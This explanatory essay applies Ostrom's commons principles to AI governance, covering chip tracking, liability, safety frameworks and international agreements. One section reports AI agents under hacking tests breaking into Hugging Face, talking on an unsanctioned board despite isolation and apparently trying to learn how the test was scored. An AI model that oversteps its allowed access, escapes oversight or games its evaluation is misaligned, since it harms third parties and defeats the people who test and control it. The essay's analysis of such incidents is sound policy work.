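AI seems least like a village pasture in its developers' interests and their chances to learn, and the difficulty varies with the kind of harm. A herdsman who overgrazed would lose some of his own grass and could do better the next year. Fraud committed with AI happens often enough for everyone to learn from it, but most of the victims are outsiders, so developers have only a weak interest in preventing it. An AI system that escaped human control might harm its developers along with everyone else, which gives them a much stronger reason to be careful, but they might not get a second chance to apply what they learned.

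Stern then took Ostrom's principles in turn. He concluded that drawing boundaries around the users and the resource is not meaningful for a global commons. With AI, we can list the frontier developers, but nobody can define the boundaries of a society's capacity to cope. Stern thought rules suited to local conditions might carry over in some form. His example is a carbon budget lasting about 40 years, which makes more sense than a single-year target because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long.

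Stern judged the other six principles applicable, most of them with substantial changes. Ostrom wanted most users to help write the rules. Stern would include everyone with a stake, because the heaviest users of a global commons can shift the harm onto other people. He also wanted monitors to be independent of the users, because users know most about what they are taking and have a reason to under-report it. AI developers are in this position. They run the tests on their unreleased models and see the incident reports first, so a monitor who relied on them could miss what they preferred to hide.

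Stern thinks graduated sanctions and cheap ways of settling disputes are probably as important globally as locally, but harder to arrange when the parties live under different legal systems or even in different centuries.

He warned that applying the last two principles, the right to organise and nested governance, to global commons can be counterproductive, since a lower-level body may write rules that benefit its members and harm everyone else. This is his most awkward finding for Samuel. A government that let AI companies regulate themselves would be following Ostrom's seventh principle. Self-regulation protected the meadow in Törbel because the villagers who wrote the rules also needed the grass, but AI companies can prosper while other people suffer the harm.

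Stern added four principles of his own, for technological risks as well as natural resources: investing in science, combining scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, planning for institutions to change, and involving several types of institution. Investing in science would help with the largest gap in Samuel's account, which is that nobody has measured absorptive capacity. Stern observed that when the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act as if the most optimistic projection were true.

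### Other uses of Ostrom for AI

More recent writing that applies Ostrom's ideas to digital technology often concerns a different resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* is about AI that groups might own and run through trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative Advantage* proposes global commons for science and innovation. In 2021 David Rozas and colleagues applied Stern's features to communities such as Wikipedia, in a paper excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*. They set aside his concern about degradation because one person's use of an online encyclopedia takes nothing from others. Such work may help people share data and models, but it is not evidence that companies would hold back if they were overwhelming society.

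*From Firms to Computation (2025)* comes closer to Samuel's subject. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that can separate competition within groups from competition between them. Selfish members may do best within a group, but groups of cooperators do better than other groups. The paper treats Ostrom's principles as ways of weakening competition within groups so that competition between groups can outweigh it. This theory explains why the principles might work for AI, but it still needs evidence that they do.

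### When nobody knows where the limit is

Samuel describes a point at which society tips into disaster, but she can't say where it is. Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games to study how much this uncertainty matters.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one such game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

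A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20 if the group succeeded. When the risk was 90%, each player in a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep only €4. Success was clearly better, but only about half the groups at that risk level achieved it. Across the whole experiment, most groups failed, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that they tended to miss the target by a small margin, so they paid for most of the protection and got none of it.

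Those players at least knew the target. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that groups almost always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the pair's follow-up experiment, published in 2014. Groups of ten bought poker chips to prevent a disaster that would cost each player €15. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group.

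| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Groups that avoided it |
|---|---|
| 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None |
| Between 135 and 165 | None |
| Between 100 and 200 | None |

The results fall so sharply because a wider range makes each chip worth less to its buyer. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the ten players together gain €2, which is the same problem as in Hardin's pasture. With a range of 140 to 160, the chip is worth about €0.80 to its buyer, still less than its €1 price. It is worth more than €1 only with the narrowest range, at about €1.55.

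Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% when players knew they needed $120, and 42% when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that it was between $108 and $132. Their chance was 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement over 42% was not statistically significant. These groups would have been completely safe if each player had paid $22, which is $2 more than a fair share of the expected threshold, but only a fifth of the groups raised enough.

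Games played for $40 are a rough guide to how companies with billions at stake will behave. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change how committed free riders behaved. But the players in all these games knew that a threshold existed and roughly how to stay on the safe side of it. AI developers don't agree on either point, so a shared fear of disaster is unlikely to hold them back without some form of enforcement.

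### Ozone and climate

Governments faced this problem when they set out to protect the ozone layer. Hurlstone and colleagues explain that the members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol solved it by threatening to restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. This turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, and the agreement became one of the most effective environmental treaties ever negotiated.

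Climate agreements have relied much more on fear of the threshold. In 2009 governments agreed in Copenhagen to keep warming below 2°C, and a year later they were discussing 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both figures, but countries have pledged less than either goal requires. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level, although the Paris goals refer to averages over longer periods. The atmosphere is Samuel's own example of a commons, but so far it is a better example of the tragedy than of a solution.

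An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty by denying advanced chips, or access to members' markets, to countries that refused to join. The threat would have little effect on a country that could make its own chips and had enough customers at home. The agreement would also be harder to police than the ozone treaty, because a customs officer can test a canister of refrigerant but cannot tell from outside a data centre what its computers are training.

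## How far AI governance has followed Ostrom's principles since 2023

### Tracking the chips

Regulators can't tell from outside a data centre what its computers are training. In Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, Avital Balwit, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, proposed a way for them to find out. Her proposal begins with a registry that would record the owner of every advanced AI chip and be updated at each sale. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, and manufacturers already gave each chip a number that is hard to remove.

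Anyone with many chips would also have to register a training run before starting it. The developer would declare what it planned to train, what safety measures it had, how its previous model had done in safety tests and which tests it would run on the new one. To let regulators check these declarations, the chips could store occasional snapshots of their calculations, an idea Balwit took from the Harvard researcher Yonadav Shavit. The regulator could fine an offender, confiscate its chips or stop the run, and Balwit wanted it to act within weeks or months. Export controls would keep chips out of countries that did not enforce the rules.

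Even a perfect registry would measure only an input to AI. If developers learned to get the same abilities from fewer chips, the registry would show no change while the strain on society grew. Balwit herself warned that such a system is "only as good as the standards it enforces".

American lawmakers have proposed tracking AI chips, which fits Ostrom's principle of monitoring, but have left out most of her other principles. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported that tens of thousands of chips were being smuggled past export controls each year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,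 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. One of the other two export bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

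The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice.

Another permitted method is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Researchers at Georgetown University put its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip.

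On 30 November, without waiting for a law, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's location and identity (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor the total number of chips in use.

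Even perfect tracking would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips would never move. In November the Commerce Department tried to close this gap by requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China. On 3 December he told Scott's committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he added that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

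The senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting them to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. Huang said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that he had believed the company was not diverting chips.

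Nvidia had a conflict of interest as the monitor, because it earned money from every chip it sold to Megaspeed and could lose a customer by investigating closely. By contrast, a farmer who checks his neighbours' water gates has a reason to catch a thief, because some of the stolen water is his.

Congress also wants tracking for a different purpose from Balwit's. She would have used it to check every large developer against safety standards. Scott opened the hearing by saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and the bills would hold back Chinese developers without limiting what American ones could train. Samuel gave tracking as an example of monitoring a commons, but the bills would use it to compete in the race she wanted people to stop believing in.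 American developers could still cause the harm that such monitoring is meant to prevent.

Incident reporting comes closer to monitoring the resource itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These reports could eventually show whether harm is rising, though the state depends on companies to submit them.

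### Liability is not a graduated sanction

Samuel matches Ostrom's fifth principle with making companies liable for the harm they cause. Such liability could stop a tragedy of the commons without any of the institutions Ostrom describes. If a court made one of Hardin's ten herdsmen pay his neighbours the $135 that his extra cow costs them, his gain of $85 would become a loss of $50. He would then have no reason to add the cow, even if nobody had agreed on a limit or counted his animals.

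Graduated sanctions can take effect earlier than liability. A village can fine a man for grazing one cow too many before the pasture is damaged, and the fine reassures his neighbours that they are not the only ones obeying the rule. Liability usually applies only after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to a particular company. Someone who loses her savings to an AI-written fraud may never learn whose model the fraudster used.

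Liability also deters least where the possible damage is greatest. If a company worth $100 billion releases a new model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion, because it cannot pay more than it is worth.

Governments have moved in both directions on liability. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. A separate EU directive applies strict product liability, which does not require proof of fault, to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026.

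Some newer laws contain graduated sanctions. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These are tiny amounts for companies that spend billions on computing. Fines under the EU's AI Act could hurt such companies more. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and regulators must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted.

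### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

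California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). METR's findings concern what the agents did, not whether OpenAI's precautions met the law's requirements, which the court has yet to decide.

The case shows that a state can sue on behalf of people whose individual losses would be too small or too hard to prove in private lawsuits. But suing is slow. Four months passed between the break-in and the filing, and a judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times. Ostrom's irrigators, by comparison, could fine a water thief within days. A win for California would still give every other developer a reason to isolate its agents properly, even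 those that have never had an accident.

### The Paris Call and the nuclear precedent

For the eighth principle, nested governance, Samuel looked to international coordination. The most recent agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

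The Paris signatories at least chose sensible subjects. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas on criteria that include whether harm crosses borders and whether companies could escape strict rules by moving. It finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and incident monitoring, which are close to what the signatories promised. The benefits are lower or mixed for chip distribution, where Congress has been most active.

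Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be much faster than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, seven years after the UN General Assembly called in 1961 for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

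The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has most of what the Paris Call lacks. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading rivals, backed it, and nearly every country has joined. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, but there is no comparable figure for a dangerous quantity of AI.

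The nuclear safeguards system is also nested. National authorities keep accounts of nuclear material, regional bodies such as Euratom in Europe run their own inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their work. The equivalent layers for AI would be something like company policies, state and national laws, and an international inspectorate. The lower layers exist in some places, but there is no inspectorate to connect them.

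Yet the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward precedent for Samuel, because it did not slow the leading nuclear powers. It recognised five of them and aimed to keep other countries from joining them. The world had about 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. American chip policy already takes a similar approach, since it tries to deny a rival the technology while American companies keep building. Treaties in which the superpowers limited their own missiles, such as those of 1972 and 1987, would be a closer model for what Samuel wants.

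### The five principles without a match

Lawmakers have made some progress with the first principle, clear boundaries, by defining who belongs to the community, but nobody has defined the boundaries of the resource. California's law applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. That definition is workable, though a company that trained a dangerous model with fewer calculations would fall outside it.

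The second principle requires limits that fit the circumstances and costs that match the benefits. The closest thing to such limits is in companies' safety policies. A developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has them. These policies limit the danger from each model, but not how fast a company can release products. They also do not require the companies that disrupt society most to pay the most towards helping it adjust.

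Several of these promises now depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise says that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

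In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Time reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic had already reasoned that if a rival went ahead without safeguards, doing the same would add little risk, which is the excuse Samuel attributed to AI companies.

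Making restraint conditional can be reasonable, since the threat to race sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the rival has to know how the firm will respond. OpenAI says in its clause under what condition it may relax its safeguards, but not what it would do if a rival strengthened its own, and OpenAI alone decides whether the condition has been met.

The third principle is that the people affected by the rules should help write them. Companies write their own safety policies and can change them without asking anyone. The public has more influence over legislation than over these policies, but industry influences legislation too. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier export bill of his.

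Ostrom's sixth principle calls for a cheap and quick place to settle disputes, and none exists for AI. Disputes go to court instead, including one between Anthropic and the American government over the limits the company had placed on military use of its models. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that a federal court in California granted the company a preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction protects a party while the case continues and does not settle who is right.

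The same dispute bears on the seventh principle, under which governments leave users free to make their own rules. A company set limits on its own product, and a government department punished it for doing so. Companies that wanted to make rules together would also have to deal with competition law, which protects customers from cartels by restricting agreements between rivals to hold back production. A government that wanted AI companies to agree on a slower pace might have to exempt them. It would also have good reason to supervise whatever they agreed, given Stern's warning about bodies that write rules for their own benefit.

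### Are institutions forming, or is competition outrunning them?

Three years is a short time compared with the age of the long-lasting institutions in Ostrom's 1990 book, the youngest of which was already about a century old. Since Samuel wrote, frontier developers have published the first policies tying their safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities, and American states have passed their first laws on frontier models, which carry fines for violations. A hopeful reader can see these as the lower layers of a nested system taking shape, with each layer still weak but easier to strengthen now that it exists than it would be to create from nothing.

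AI rules have arrived more slowly than new AI models, which supports the pessimists. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026 and the Commerce Department uses the full year that the March version allows, chip tracking will become compulsory 31 months after Cotton introduced the bill. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. While governments were adding rules, Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its safety policy because its competitors had not made the same promise. New laws are stronger evidence of progress than new pledges, but none of the laws described here limits how fast a company may develop or deploy AI.

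A case from early December fits either reading. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and told the American government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

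Two fierce competitors had publicly agreed on how to handle a shared danger, and many of the institutions Ostrom studied began the same way. But they limited only who could see the discoveries and set no limit on how quickly they would make more. They also named no outsider to check that they kept the agreement.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Her argument is close to the one Samuel set out to refute, but it is a good one in this case, because a flaw in a widely used code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and banks need to learn of it before thieves do. The argument is much weaker for a new model, which poses no danger until somebody builds it.
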